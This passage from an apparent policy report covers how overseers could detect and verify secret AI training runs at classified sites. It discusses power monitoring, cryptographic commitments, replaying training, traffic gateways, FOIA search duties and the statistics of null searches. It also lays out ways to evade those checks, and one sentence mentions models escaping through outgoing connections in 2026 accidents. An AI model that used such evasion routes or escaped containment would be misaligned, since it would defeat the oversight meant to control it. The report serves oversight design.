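Kimpson and colleagues then tried eight general ways of hiding the rhythm, at 46 settings. At 43 of those settings, the software still detected at least 95% of the training. The most effective method they found hid 73% of the five-minute recordings. But a frontier run lasts much longer than five minutes, and when they combined a day's evidence, they caught 87% of the runs that used this method, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per run. Most of the runs that escaped would probably have escaped the same test however long it went on.

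A small model whose training was hidden in this way needed 93% more computation to reach the same quality. If the same increase applied to the example run, it would need about 135 million chip-hours, or 15% of a year's capacity at the 100,000-chip site. An operator that hid the run from the power meter would then leave a much larger gap in its chip-hour balance. But the test model had only 30 million weights, and the increase could be quite different for a model with a trillion.

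The software detects a regular rhythm, which doesn't always come from training. When Kimpson and colleagues simulated other repetitive work, including inference requests that arrived in regular waves, their detection methods labelled at least 97% of the recordings as training. The software would also flag a site with permission to train small models, and the auditor would still have to work out how large each run was.

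### What nobody has tested at a classified site

No one has published a test of the classifier or the facility meter at a classified site. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight chips at once. Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a working data centre. They based their simulated training on published data, but built the simulated inference themselves and have not checked it against real recordings.

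A classified site could be harder to monitor than either study assumed. NNSA plans to use its new cloud for simulation, for example, and a simulation that repeats the same steps may look like training. An auditor would also need recordings from a period without training to set the alarm correctly. If the agency had already begun a covert run, it could supply recordings that included that run, and the auditor would treat its rhythm as normal.

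Batteries or other storage between the chips and the meter could smooth out the rhythm. An agency might have a good reason to install them, which is to hide its power use from foreign spies. The auditor could then put the meter between the storage and the chips. Sensors closer to the chips can also pick up more detail. Kimpson and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Gargiulo and Kulp, who clamped a probe around a chip's power cables and identified training with 97% accuracy.

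The agency would probably object to sending detailed power readings out of a secret building. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors read the power meters on site under the owner's supervision, as nuclear inspectors do. The owner could also take apart a random sample of the meters to check that they contained only what they should.

### Training declared as inference

An agency with many users can say that its chips were busy answering their questions, but an auditor can check whether that much inference is believable. Suppose the agency says that the 70 million chip-hours of the example run were used to serve a model with a trillion weights, at 10% utilisation. Inference takes about two operations per weight for each token, so the chips would have processed about 12.5 trillion tokens in 90 days. If the agency had 50,000 users, each would have accounted for about 2.8 million tokens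 a day, or about two million words.

People couldn't read or write that much text, but automated agents could, so the auditor could ask what the agents produced and who received it. Even if the system deletes questions and answers after each session, the agency could keep hourly token totals for each group of users. Cost is a poor reason to keep no records, since Baker and colleagues estimate that storing usage data adds about 0.01% or less to the cost of inference.

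Reinforcement learning is more difficult because it includes real inference. The model produces many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and the developers' software uses the scores to change the weights. The new version of the model then makes the next attempts. Suppose the example run worked this way and spent 80% of its time producing attempts. The operator could declare 56 million chip-hours of inference and 14 million of training. Both figures would accurately describe what the chips were doing, but the overseer would be badly misled about the size of the training run. A reporting rule can prevent this by counting inference as part of the training run whenever its results help to change a model's weights.

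The detection methods would not solve this problem by themselves. In Rahman and Tajdari's tests, the classifier caught at least 87% of training that was mixed with large amounts of inference or in which the model learned while answering requests. But a developer may produce the attempts on one group of chips and update the weights on another. A classifier would then correctly label most of the chips as doing inference. Kimpson and colleagues' software is designed to detect chips that train in step with one another, so it might detect only the smaller group that updates the weights.

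An auditor could learn more by checking where the model's answers went and how often its weights changed. A model that serves analysts may keep the same weights for weeks, while one in reinforcement learning receives new weights repeatedly during the run. If the site recorded a digital fingerprint of the weights every hour, the auditor could see the difference without reading any classified questions or answers.

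## Proving that training records are true without disclosing them

An agency that keeps every record of a training run can still rewrite the records before an inspector arrives. Giving the inspector copies as the records are made would prevent this, but the copies would include classified documents and the model's weights, which the agency may refuse to release. Cryptography partly solves this problem. The agency can give the inspector a short code that fixes the records' contents without revealing them, and the inspector can later test whether those records describe what the machines did.

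### Fingerprints and chained logs

A hash function is a public procedure that turns a file of any size into a short code, called a fingerprint. The widely used SHA-256 always produces 64 characters, which begin 2cf24dba for the word "hello" and 185f8db3 for "Hello". Nobody knows a practical way to recover a file from its fingerprint or to make a second file with the same fingerprint. An agency makes a hash commitment by giving a log's fingerprint to an overseer. If the agency shows the overseer the log five years later, the overseer can recompute the fingerprint and see whether anyone has changed even a single character.

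Very short records need extra protection because an outsider can guess them. If the agency fingerprints the line "Chip-hours today: 780,000", anyone can fingerprint the same line with every number up to a million and look for a match. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, assume that a specialised chip can compute 200 trillion fingerprints a second. At that rate, the search would finish almost instantly. The usual remedy is to add a long random number to the record and keep the number secret until the inspection.

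A hash commitment proves that the file existed when the agency lodged the fingerprint and that nobody has altered it since, but not that its contents are true. If engineers at the example site log 30 million chip-hours for a run that used 70 million, the false log still gets a valid fingerprint.

An append-only log links many commitments together. The agency fingerprints the first day's log, then fingerprints each later day's log together with the previous day's fingerprint. If, after day 90, someone changes the log for day 40, every fingerprint from day 40 onward changes, so an overseer who holds only the day 90 fingerprint will notice. A matching fingerprint shows that nobody has removed, inserted or reordered entries since the overseer received it. Until then the agency can rebuild the whole chain, so it should give the overseer a fingerprint every day instead of once at the end. Two overseers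 should also compare their fingerprints to check that both come from the same log.

A variant called a Merkle tree lets an overseer check one record without seeing the others. The agency fingerprints each record, then fingerprints the results in pairs, and repeats this until only one fingerprint is left, which it lodges. For a log of a million records, about 20 intermediate fingerprints are enough to prove that a particular record was included.

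The agency can commit to much more than logs. The scheme in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) publishes fingerprints of items including the dataset, the starting weights and the list of settings for each run. An agency that lodged these before training started could not substitute a more respectable dataset afterwards.

### Shavit's proposal of 2023

To find out whether a committed record is true, someone has to compare it with the computation. The best-known plan for doing this came from Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after a Google DeepMind language model, he proposed the following procedure:

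1. Software built into each AI chip occasionally takes a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory and stores its fingerprint.
2. The developer keeps a training transcript, which records the data, the settings, the code and the checkpoints, and commits to it with a fingerprint.
3. An inspector picks chips at random, reads the stored fingerprints and asks the developer which run each snapshot came from.
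4. The developer loads the transcript for that run into a computing cluster that both sides trust.
5. The cluster starts from one checkpoint, repeats the declared training and compares the result with the next checkpoint. It does this for a random sample of segments.
6. If the segments match and the snapshot fits the transcript, the inspector can rely on the transcript to check the size of the run and the rules on data. The weights and data never leave the cluster.

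The third step requires checking only a small number of chips. If the example run used 32,500 of an operator's million chips, an inspector who checked 91 at random would have a 95% chance of including at least one that had taken part. This works only if the inspector has a full list of the chips and the owner cannot alter the software that takes the snapshots.

Repeating the fifth step for every segment would take as much computing power as the original training. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, point out that a government doing this for every model would need as much computing power as all the developers together. They looked for checks that take less computing power and could be run on every segment, so that the auditor would need to re-run only the suspicious ones.

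Their main check relies on a model's tendency to briefly memorize its most recent training data. They measure memorization of a text by subtracting the model's error on that text from its average error on text it has never seen. In their experiments, this difference for a batch of training data was on average highest at the checkpoint saved right after that batch. If the developer made up the checkpoint or declared the wrong data, this peak should be missing.

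The auditor can use the same effect to put an upper limit on the share of declared data that the developer left out of training. Suppose the auditor chooses a threshold for the increase in memorization at a given checkpoint, such that only 10% of unseen texts fall below it. If 2% of the declared texts fall below that threshold, at most about a fifth of the declared texts can have been left out, because a larger missing share would have put more than 2% below it.

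Choi and colleagues tested their methods on GPT-2 and on models with up to a billion weights, using as little as 1.3% of the original computation. They describe the methods as heuristics, not proofs, and accept that an auditor would almost certainly miss a change to only a few documents. Two years later, Baker and colleagues still listed as an open problem how to detect data and code designed to fool partial re-runs. The methods also depend on an auditor who is allowed to see the data and weights and will keep them secret. This requirement is a serious obstacle between rival states but a much smaller one for an inspector general with the right clearances.

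### Why a repeated computation may not match

Computers round after almost every operation, so the order in which a chip adds numbers can change the answer. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in the 16-bit format whose largest number is 65,504. Adding 65,504 and −65,504 and then 1 gives 1. Adding −65,504 and 1 first gives −65,503, which the format can't represent, so the chip rounds it to −65,504, and adding 65,504 then gives 0. Different chips add in different orders. In another example from the paper, the same short multiplication gave 0 on one Nvidia chip and 0.002 on another.

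Training repeats such operations trillions of times, and each step builds on the last, so an honest developer who repeated the whole example run could end up with different weights. But according to *SciCheck* (2026), a few training steps from a committed starting point, with committed data, can be repeated with only rounding differences.

An auditor can allow for the remaining differences by accepting a close match. Choi and colleagues measure the error by dividing the distance between the declared checkpoint and the repeated one by the average distance that training moved the weights in that segment. If training moved them by 10 units and the two checkpoints are 0.2 apart, the error is 2%. The auditor has to choose a limit for this error, and a loose limit leaves room for small false entries, while a strict one means the auditor will sometimes accuse an honest operator.

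Another answer is to make the chips add in a fixed order. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported that this slowed inference by about 34%, compared with 61.5% for an earlier method. The slowdown has since shrunk, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek reports that it is minimal for its V4 model. The makers of the vLLM inference software have also carried out reinforcement learning in which training and inference gave identical numbers, though with a model of only 1.7 billion weights (*No More Train-Inference Mismatch*).

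The third approach records the conditions that determine the rounding and leaves the chips unchanged. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, repeated inference on several open models and got bit-for-bit identical results when he kept the same chip type, software versions, number format, division of work between chips and number of requests handled together. The exceptions were a few models that used unusual software in which the order of addition depended on chance. He also wrote a program that reproduced the results of four Nvidia chip types on ordinary processors, so an auditor might not need the original hardware. Badash and colleagues did the same for the large matrix multiplications that make up most of training and inference, and every result matched.

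These results make exact re-running much more plausible than it was in 2023, but nobody has published a bit-for-bit repeat of a segment from a run on tens of thousands of chips. Such a repeat requires records of much more than the training data and weights. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) lists driver versions, cache state and request order among many other conditions, and warns that even a complete list doesn't guarantee a match. An agency that wants its run to be checkable years later has to save its software as well as its logs.

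A zero-knowledge proof would avoid the need for a trusted cluster. It shows mathematically that a computation gave a certain result and reveals nothing else about the inputs. But producing one is slow. By one measurement, proving a single pass of about 2,000 tokens through a model with 13 billion weights took 803 seconds on one chip, which could do the pass itself in well under a second. *OVIG* (2026) finds that such proofs still take too much computation for routine training of large models. Re-running training from checkpoints takes much less computation, but *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) notes that it gives only a statistical guarantee.

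### How many segments to re-run

The strength of that guarantee depends on how many segments are false and how many the auditor repeats. If the auditor re-runs a share *s* of the segments, chosen at random after the operator has committed to all of them, and *k* segments are false, then approximately:

Chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*

The example run lasts 90 days, or 2,160 hours. If the operator saves a full checkpoint every hour, each hour is a segment that takes 32,500 chip-hours to repeat. The table gives the chance that the auditor catches at least one false hour, with a small correction because the auditor never picks the same hour twice.

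| Hours re-run | Cost at $2 a chip-hour | 1 false hour | 22 false hours (1%) | 108 false hours (5%) | 216 false hours (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 (1%) | $1.4 million | 1% | 20% | 68% | 90% |
| 108 (5%) | $7 million | 5% | 68% | 99.7% | Over 99.9% |
| 216 (10%) | $14 million | 10% | 90% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

An auditor who uses 1% of the run's compute to re-run random parts of it would probably catch an operator who lied about 5% of the run, but would almost certainly miss a single false hour. One hour of this run is about 4.6 × 10²² operations, more than enough to fine-tune a model on a small set of secret documents. Random re-running is therefore better at checking the size of a run than at finding a short, important stage within it.

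An audit is much worse value when the segments between checkpoints are long. If a developer saves a full checkpoint only once a week, repeating one segment would take about 5.5 million chip-hours and cost almost $11 million. With hourly checkpoints, an auditor could repeat 168 separate one-hour segments for the same money. Saving checkpoints hourly takes more disk space, but the disks would cost far less than repeating one weekly segment.

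### Fingerprinting everything that enters and leaves

Shavit's plan depends on software inside the chips. The 2026 proposals move the monitoring to the cables, so that inspectors could add it to existing data centres. Cankaya and colleagues designed a gateway for every link between a data centre and the outside world, which fingerprints the contents of all traffic. The auditor receives only the fingerprints, and the operator stores the traffic. Months later, the auditor can choose a fingerprint and demand the data behind it.

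The design assumes that neither side trusts the other's electronics. A glass splitter in the fibre gives the operator a copy of everything sent to the auditor, so the operator can confirm that only fingerprints leave. The gateway overwrites optional parts of each message's address label with random values the two sides generate jointly, and releases messages on a fixed schedule. This leaves much less room for either side to hide information in the traffic.

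*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Cankaya, describes a secure room inside the operator's data centre where the checking would take place. The room would contain at least three small clusters, one trusted by the operator, one by the auditor and one by a third party. Each would receive the same stored data, check it against the fingerprints and repeat the computation. A result would leave the room only if all three clusters agreed, and it could be as little as a list of the fingerprints that passed.

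If the operator can't produce data that matches a fingerprint, it has failed the check outright. If the data matches but repeating the computation gives a different answer, the operator may have lied about the job, or the equipment may be faulty. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree in advance on how to investigate failed checks, because an agreement would soon collapse if every software bug counted as cheating.

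The number of checks needed doesn't depend on the size of the site. By Cankaya's figures, 300 random checks give a 95% chance of detecting false reports if 1% of the records are false, and 3,000 checks give the same chance if 0.1% are false.

Storage is the largest cost that Cankaya and colleagues estimate. They calculate that a year's outgoing traffic from a site with 100,000 chips answering requests at full capacity would fill about 1.26 million terabytes. They put the cost of the disks at roughly €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. They chose deliberately wasteful assumptions, so the real figure could be far lower. They expect a demonstration gateway to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Their target for the whole system is less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%.

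Nobody has yet tested the full system. Companies already sell the splitters and fast fingerprinting hardware, and stock exchanges use similar equipment to record trades, but Cankaya and colleagues say that the combined design still needs testing by security specialists. The system works only if guards and sensors ensure that no other channel leads out of the building. They estimate that if replay isn't exact, unexplained differences in a model's answers could, in the worst case, carry up to 40 megabits a second out of a site with 200,000 chips. At that rate, a terabyte could leave in less than three days, so the gateway depends heavily on progress in exact replay.

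The gateway suits inference better than training because a request and its answer both cross the boundary, and an auditor can repeat the work between them with little compute. In the example run, about 67 terabytes of text would go in and a two-terabyte model would come out 90 days later. The auditor couldn't account for that model without repeating the whole run. Cankaya says that monitoring training would require a boundary around the whole cluster or taps on the much faster networks inside it.

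The operator could help simply by keeping its checkpoints on disks outside the boundary, because the gateway would then fingerprint each one as it left. A full checkpoint of 14 terabytes would take about 19 minutes to cross a single 100-gigabit link, so the link could carry even hourly checkpoints. The auditor would then have fingerprints, with independent timings, for every segment that Shavit's method might re-run.

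### Fingerprints of a classified run

These proposals mainly address companies that answer to a government and states that check one another. But when a legislature checks its own government's secret training run, its cleared inspectors can lawfully read at least some of the data, so one accredited replay cluster might be enough. Someone outside the agency that made the records should still hold a copy of the fingerprints.

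The agency's inspector general is a natural holder for the list, and a second holder outside the executive branch, such as the Government Accountability Office, would make it harder to lose or replace the list quietly. Shavit suggests that chips at sites with no outside connection could store their fingerprints until an inspector collects them. This avoids a network link but leaves the evidence with the operator until collection.

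Even the existence of the fingerprints may be secret. Suppose a site that had never sent any began sending one every hour on 1 January 2027 and stopped on 31 March. The holder would learn that something important had run there for 90 days. To avoid this, every agency with AI chips could send one fingerprint a day covering the logs of all its sites, including idle ones, whether or not it was training a model. The list would look the same however much training the agency did, so an official could reasonably treat it as unclassified.

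A daily fingerprint is also small enough to print. A year's worth is 365 lines of 64 characters, which a courier could carry out on a few sheets of paper. The agency would then not have to open an outgoing connection from a classified building, the kind of connection that models used to get out in the accidents of 2026.

Suppose a committee first hears of the example run in 2031. Its cleared staff could collect the 90 daily fingerprints from the holder, ask the agency for the logs and check that the logs match the fingerprints. They would then choose 22 hours of the run at random and have an accredited cluster repeat them, which would take a thousand H100s about 30 days. A cluster of a different size from the original would normally add numbers in a different order, so the staff would have to accept a close match instead of an exact one, or reproduce the original order in software.

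The committee could also identify missing records. If the agency could produce matching logs for only 88 of the 90 days, the committee would know which two days to ask about, even if no copies of the missing logs survived, but it would not know what they contained. By contrast, when the CIA destroyed its MKULTRA files, later investigators had no list of what had been there.

A Merkle tree could also let a reviewer cleared for one compartment out of ten confirm that that compartment's documents were on the committed list of training data, without seeing the other nine parts of the list. If the replay cluster output only "match" or "no match", an inspector could order a check on data without being cleared to read it.

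### Runs that nobody logged

None of these methods can reveal an unrecorded training run on unmonitored chips. An agency could submit accurate fingerprints every day for one data centre while training a model at another, and every file the committee requested would match. Re-running segments wouldn't expose the hidden run either, because the auditor chooses them from transcripts the agency supplied.

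Commitments become more useful when overseers have an independent list of chips. If the law required a daily fingerprint for every AI chip an agency owned or rented, including idle ones, the inspector general could compare the chips in the logs with the serial numbers on the invoices. In the example run, if 32,500 invoiced chips had no log entries, that alone would be a breach, and the inspector could act without knowing what the chips had computed. The logs would also supply the declared hours for compute accounting. But if the chips were on neither list, the overseer would have no fingerprint to check and would have to find the site through its electricity use, suppliers or staff.

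## The duty to search for records, and its limits

Without a lead from outside, an agency's own staff may be the only people who could find a hidden training run, because they can search the agency's bills, machine logs and stored files. US law requires them to search when a member of the public requests records or a committee, court or inspector demands them. Some laws also require organisations to check themselves on a schedule and have an official sign the result, but no public rule requires this for AI training.

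### When a member of the public asks

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) of 1966 lets anyone request records from a federal agency. The agency has 20 days to decide whether it will comply, as explained by the D.C. Circuit (2015), the federal appeals court in Washington. The requester can appeal against a refusal and then sue, or go straight to court if the agency misses its deadline. The Act doesn't cover Congress or the president's closest advisers. It covers a contractor's files only if the contractor stores them as part of managing an agency's records, so it probably wouldn't cover a cloud company's own logs of the example run.

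According to FOIA Wiki's *Sufficiency of an Agency's Search*, a judge decides whether an agency's search was adequate, not whether it found every record, though the agency can't ignore clear signs that more records exist. The test comes mainly from two cases, which the federal trial court in Washington (D.D.C.) quoted in *Hall et al v. Central Intelligence Agency* (2022). In 1983, in Harold Weisberg's case seeking the FBI's scientific tests from the Kennedy assassination, the appeals court required an agency to show "beyond material doubt" that its search was "reasonably calculated to uncover all relevant documents". In 1990, in a case brought by the writer Carl Oglesby, the court said an agency could prove this with a sworn statement that gives the search terms and the type of search, and confirms that staff searched all files likely to contain relevant records.

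Judges give these statements substantial weight and presume officials made them in good faith, but they reject some. In a ruling reproduced by CYRILLA, a database of digital rights law, a judge found a statement from the Justice Department's National Security Division too vague because it gave no search terms, even though the request had named people and companies.

In April 2025 the D.C. Circuit (2025) rejected a CIA search for records about missing service members because the agency had used truncated search terms that could not reasonably be expected to find those records. The Justice Department's *Hall v. CIA* (2022) reports that a trial judge had accepted the CIA's account of its search as reasonably detailed, in what appears to be the same lawsuit, which dates from 2004.

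A search could easily miss a hidden training run and still pass this test. Suppose someone requests all records of large AI training runs, and a clerk searches the agency's email for "training run" and "AI model". If the engineers used a codename for the run and the bills listed it as cloud services, the clerk would find nothing and could truthfully swear to having searched.

### Files that agencies need not search

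Since 1984, the CIA's director has been able to exempt "operational files" from FOIA searches. These files cover the conduct of foreign intelligence operations, the technical means of collecting intelligence, and background checks on possible sources. Congress allowed this partly because CIA staff were spending a lot of time reviewing files from which they could release almost nothing. It later gave similar exemptions to the NSA and other intelligence agencies.

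The definition might cover a model trained to break into foreign computer networks, because that is a technical means of collecting intelligence, but it would not clearly cover one that summarises reports for analysts. One exception to the exemption applies to the subject of an official investigation into illegal or improper intelligence activity. A member of the public could therefore make the CIA search exempt files for the example run if a committee were already investigating it, but the exception would do little to help the public discover the run.

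An agency can also refuse to say whether it has any records. The National Archives' *FY 2026 NARA Chief FOIA Officer Report* (2026) calls this a Glomar response, which an agency may give if admitting that records exist would itself harm an interest that FOIA protects. The name comes from the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship the CIA used in 1974 to try to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. In 2012 the D.C. Circuit upheld the NSA's refusal to say whether it had records of dealings with Google after a cyberattack, without requiring the agency to search first.

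A Glomar response is no longer valid once the government has officially acknowledged the subject. In 2013 the same court ruled that the CIA could not refuse to say whether it had records about drone strikes, because officials had discussed the strikes so openly. An anonymous remark to a reporter generally doesn't count as official acknowledgement. The Pentagon's plan to train models on classified data became public through such a remark, so a request about a particular run under the plan might well get a Glomar response.

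### The lawsuit over the AI review framework

A current lawsuit over the White House's unpublished framework for reviewing AI models before release shows how much an outsider can learn when an agency does search. CBS News notes that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or say who took part in a review, so a FOIA request is one of the few ways for the public to find out.

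On 7 August 2026 Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, asked four federal bodies for the framework's text, its legal basis and the names of participating companies. It also asked about GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse where AI companies help find and fix software flaws. Its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) sought records of the search itself as well, including the search terms, the places searched and any certifications by individual staff. Ten days later the Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it had limited resources to search and would need more than 20 days.

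Protect Democracy sued on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) alleges that the agencies failed to speed up the requests or produce the records. It does not allege secret training, and Protect Democracy said it was not seeking the classified tests. The organization asked the court to make the agencies prove by 15 September that they had searched adequately.

The two sides reached an agreement in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, but the government still declined to produce the key documents. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's letter of 30 October. Officials had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and withheld every page:

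- the framework, seven pages long and dated 31 July
- a seven-page draft executive order from May, which the government identified as the record of its legal authority
- 28 messages, mostly emails to AI companies, that named "trusted partners" cleared for early access to a model

The government withheld the framework partly under the exemption for classified national security information, although a White House official had told reporters in August that the framework was unclassified. Both statements could be true, because classification rules have long let senior officials classify a document after someone has requested it. Bot Mutiny, a small news site, had found no court ruling on the government's reasons by 6 November.

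The list of withheld records, known as a Vaughn index, gives the framework's title, date and length, which an overseer could use to demand the document. It includes nothing described as GOLD EAGLE's terms of participation. An outsider can't tell whether no such document exists, another office holds it, or the search missed it. Records of the search might have shown which of these is true, but the narrower request that the parties agreed on in September apparently left them out.

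### When a committee, court or inspector demands it

FOIA gives agencies no authority to withhold information from Congress, so an agency can't use a Glomar response or the rule on operational files to refuse a committee. Committees can also request records from particular systems, such as the job logs of one data centre, and can issue subpoenas. They may soon use these powers more, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that members of the incoming Democratic majorities have promised inquiries into AI companies, chips, data centres and surveillance.

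But enforcing a subpoena against the executive branch can take years. House Republicans subpoenaed Justice Department files on a failed gun-trafficking operation in 2011, and the resulting lawsuit did not end until 2019. During a delay that long, an agency could lawfully destroy many of the records of a training run under the general schedules.

A court can stop that by ordering an agency to preserve records before anyone decides who may see them. IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026) describes an order of 23 November about Project Meridian, a Pentagon advisory panel on future weapons. The Pentagon had already promised to keep the relevant records, but Judge Amy Berman Jackson still issued the order, partly because nobody had told the court how long MITRE, the contractor running the project, kept its files. The order covers messages,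 drafts and meeting notes, including material MITRE received. The Pentagon had two days to confirm that it had sent the order to the people concerned. An overseer investigating the example run would want a similar order, addressed to the agency and its cloud company, before asking either to search.

A search between states needs some international authority. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) suggests search warrants approved by an international judge whom the host country has agreed to. The nearest precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets a member request a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state. The other state can't refuse, but no member has ever requested one.

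A demand from a powerful body does not guarantee a thorough search. In 1975, CIA staff searching records on behalf of Senate investigators missed the MKULTRA finance papers that a colleague found in 1977 while answering FOIA requests.

### The CIA director's order of 1973

In May 1973 James Schlesinger, then the CIA's director, learned that the agency had helped a former officer who burgled the office of Daniel Ellsberg's psychiatrist. Ellsberg had leaked the Pentagon Papers. Schlesinger ordered all employees to report any activity, past or present, that might fall outside the agency's legal charter, and invited former employees to do the same.

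Their reports filled nearly 700 pages, which became known as the "family jewels". They described the CIA opening Americans' mail, watching journalists and collecting files on opponents of the Vietnam War. William Colby, the next director, told the leaders of the congressional committees that oversaw the CIA about the reports. The public learned of the domestic spying from the New York Times in December 1974, and the CIA released the collection, with deletions, in 2007.

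Schlesinger's order worked well because it went to people instead of filing systems. Staff could report an activity even if its files were gone or its name didn't reveal what it was, and they needed no outsider to tell them what to look for. But they had to judge whether an activity was outside the charter. An engineer who believed the example run was lawful would have had no reason to report it. A modern version should ask employees about a fact, such as whether they have worked on a training run above a certain size.

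Scher cites Schlesinger's order as a precedent for leaders who want staff to take compliance seriously. He notes that rivals could see such an order, but he doesn't count it as verification in the usual sense.

### The search for secret UFO programmes

In December 2022, after some former officials alleged that the government and its contractors were hiding recovered alien spacecraft, Congress ordered an even broader search. It required the Pentagon's All-domain Anomaly Resolution Office to review the government's records on unidentified objects back to 1945, including records of any restricted programme that officials had not properly reported to Congress.

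The office searched classified and public archives and interviewed about 30 people. It asked the officials who oversee special access programmes about the programmes those people had named. It also put the claims to executives of the companies involved, who denied them on the record, and had a laboratory test a piece of metal that supposedly came from an alien craft.

In its first historical report, published in March 2024, the office found no evidence of alien technology or of a programme to copy it. Some of the programmes that witnesses had described were real secret programmes unrelated to aliens. Another, Kona Blue, was a proposed special access programme that the Department of Homeland Security had rejected. The metal was an ordinary manufactured alloy.

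The office found a rejected proposal, which suggests that its search was fairly thorough. But the office was part of the department it was investigating, and it had not interviewed David Grusch, the former intelligence officer whose testimony had made the allegations famous. It also relied on the government's lists of secret programmes, which might omit a programme that officials had never registered.

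In December 2023 Congress gave every agency 300 days to identify its records on unidentified objects and told agencies to send copies to the National Archives. Senators had also proposed an independent board to review agencies' decisions about releasing records, but Congress left it out of the final law, so no outside board can challenge an agency that misses or hides a record.

### What a search duty for AI training would contain

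A law could combine these precedents with proposals already made for AI. The numbers in the table are illustrative.

| Part | What an agency would have to do | Existing proposal | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute trigger | List every project that used more than a million chip-hours in a year, and any training on classified data | None for a search of this kind | Compute thresholds in reporting laws |
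| Named record systems | Search job logs, chip inventories, power readings, payment files and retired records | Scher: auditable records of computing work, code changes and meetings | Sworn FOIA search statements |
| Contractors | Have every company that supplied computing or trained a model do the same search | Scher: duties on AI developers themselves | The Project Meridian order |
| Signed statement | Certify the result, even if the search found nothing | Scher: statements from at least five employees in different divisions | Company accounts; annual intelligence certifications |
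| Sample checks | Let an inspector test the result | Scher: inspectors request selected records | Financial audits |

A million chip-hours on H100s is about 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations, a seventh of the EU's threshold. A search by quantity doesn't require knowing the project's name, which the clerk searching email would have needed. To keep each project below a million chip-hours, the operator of the example run would have to divide the work among more than 70 project names. The trigger would miss research on small machines, though. Scher cites an estimate that developers needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents to work out about half of the new methods used in two leading models.

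Signed statements have a precedent in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which makes chief executives and finance chiefs certify their companies' financial reports, with up to 20 years in prison for wilfully certifying a false one. The heads of US intelligence agencies must already certify each year that they have given the intelligence committees the information the law requires. But an agency head who considered a training run too minor to report could sign that certificate honestly. A statement about AI training should therefore list the chip-hour limit, the systems searched, and anything staff could not search.

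Scher thinks such statements require few resources but are ineffective against a highly competent adversary. They would be more useful inside a government, where the heads of computing, finance, purchasing, records and security would each have to sign. Each sees different evidence of a run, and any one of them could refuse to sign.

Financial auditors often sample individual dollars instead of invoices, so that large payments are more likely to come up. For the sample checks, an inspector could similarly pick chip-hours at random and ask what each chip was doing. The example run would make up 8% of a year's chip-hours at a site with 100,000 chips, so 36 picks would give a 95% chance of hitting it. At a site with a million chips, the inspector would need about 370 picks. The inspector would then have to examine the job itself, because an operator could have given it a false label.

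### How much a null result tells

A search that finds nothing lowers the probability that an agency has a hidden run, and a more thorough search lowers it further. Suppose 100 of 1,000 agencies have a hidden run, so the probability for any one agency is 10% before the search. If the search finds 60% of hidden runs, it exposes 60, and 40 of the 940 agencies that report nothing (4.3%) still have one. If it finds 95%, only five of the 905 agencies that report nothing (0.6%) have one.

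In general, if *p* is the chance of a hidden run before the search and *d* is the share of such runs the search would find:

Chance of a run after finding nothing = *p*(1 − *d*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)]

| Chance before the search | Search finds 20% of runs | Search finds 60% | Search finds 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.6% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 8.2% | 4.3% | 0.6% |
| 30% | 26% | 15% | 2.1% |

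An overseer with good reason for suspicion should therefore be harder to reassure. If an invoice for 32,500 chips had raised the chance of a covert run to 30%, a search that finds 60% of such runs would, if it found nothing, lower that chance only to 15%. That is still higher than the 10% that an overseer without the invoice started with.

An inspector general could estimate the detection rate of such a search by counting how many of 20 known lawful training runs the searchers found without being told which runs they were. If they found 12, the estimate would be 60%, but with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. If the search found no hidden run, a 10% starting chance that one existed would fall to between 2% and 7%. The detection rate for hidden runs would probably be lower than the test suggested, because nobody had tried to hide the 20 test runs.

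Repeating a search helps only if the second one could find what the first missed. Two independent searches that each find 60% of runs would reduce the 10% to 1.7%. But if the same staff search the same systems every year and the run is at a site missing from their list, ten clean reports provide little more assurance than one. Scher regards secret data centres as the hardest problem in verifying an international ban.

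### Why compartments lower the detection rate

Compartments create the same blind spot inside an agency. A searcher without access to a compartment may not know its codename, can't open its files and may not be allowed to question its staff. Suppose an agency's computing is divided equally among ten compartments, and the searchers have access to six and would find 95% of the runs in those. If a hidden run were equally likely to be in any of the ten, the search would have a 57% chance of finding it, and finding nothing would reduce the probability that such a run exists from 10% to 4.6%.

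But someone hiding a run would prefer a compartment that the searchers can't enter. If there is an 80% chance that the run is in one of the four closed compartments, the detection rate falls to 19%. If the search then finds nothing, there is still an 8.3% chance of a hidden run, so the overseer has learned very little.

The agency could have someone inside each compartment do the search and sign for it. An overseer with a full list of compartments could at least ask about any missing signatures. But the person who signs for a compartment may be the one hiding the run.

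Chip-hours offer a partial check on that person. Each compartment could report how many it used without saying what for, and an auditor could compare the total with the machine logs for the agency's chips. If the ten compartments reported a total of 600 million chip-hours but the logs showed 670 million, at least one report would be wrong. Somebody would have to look inside the compartments to find out which, and whether an inspector may do that depends on their legal access.

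## Who may review a classified training run

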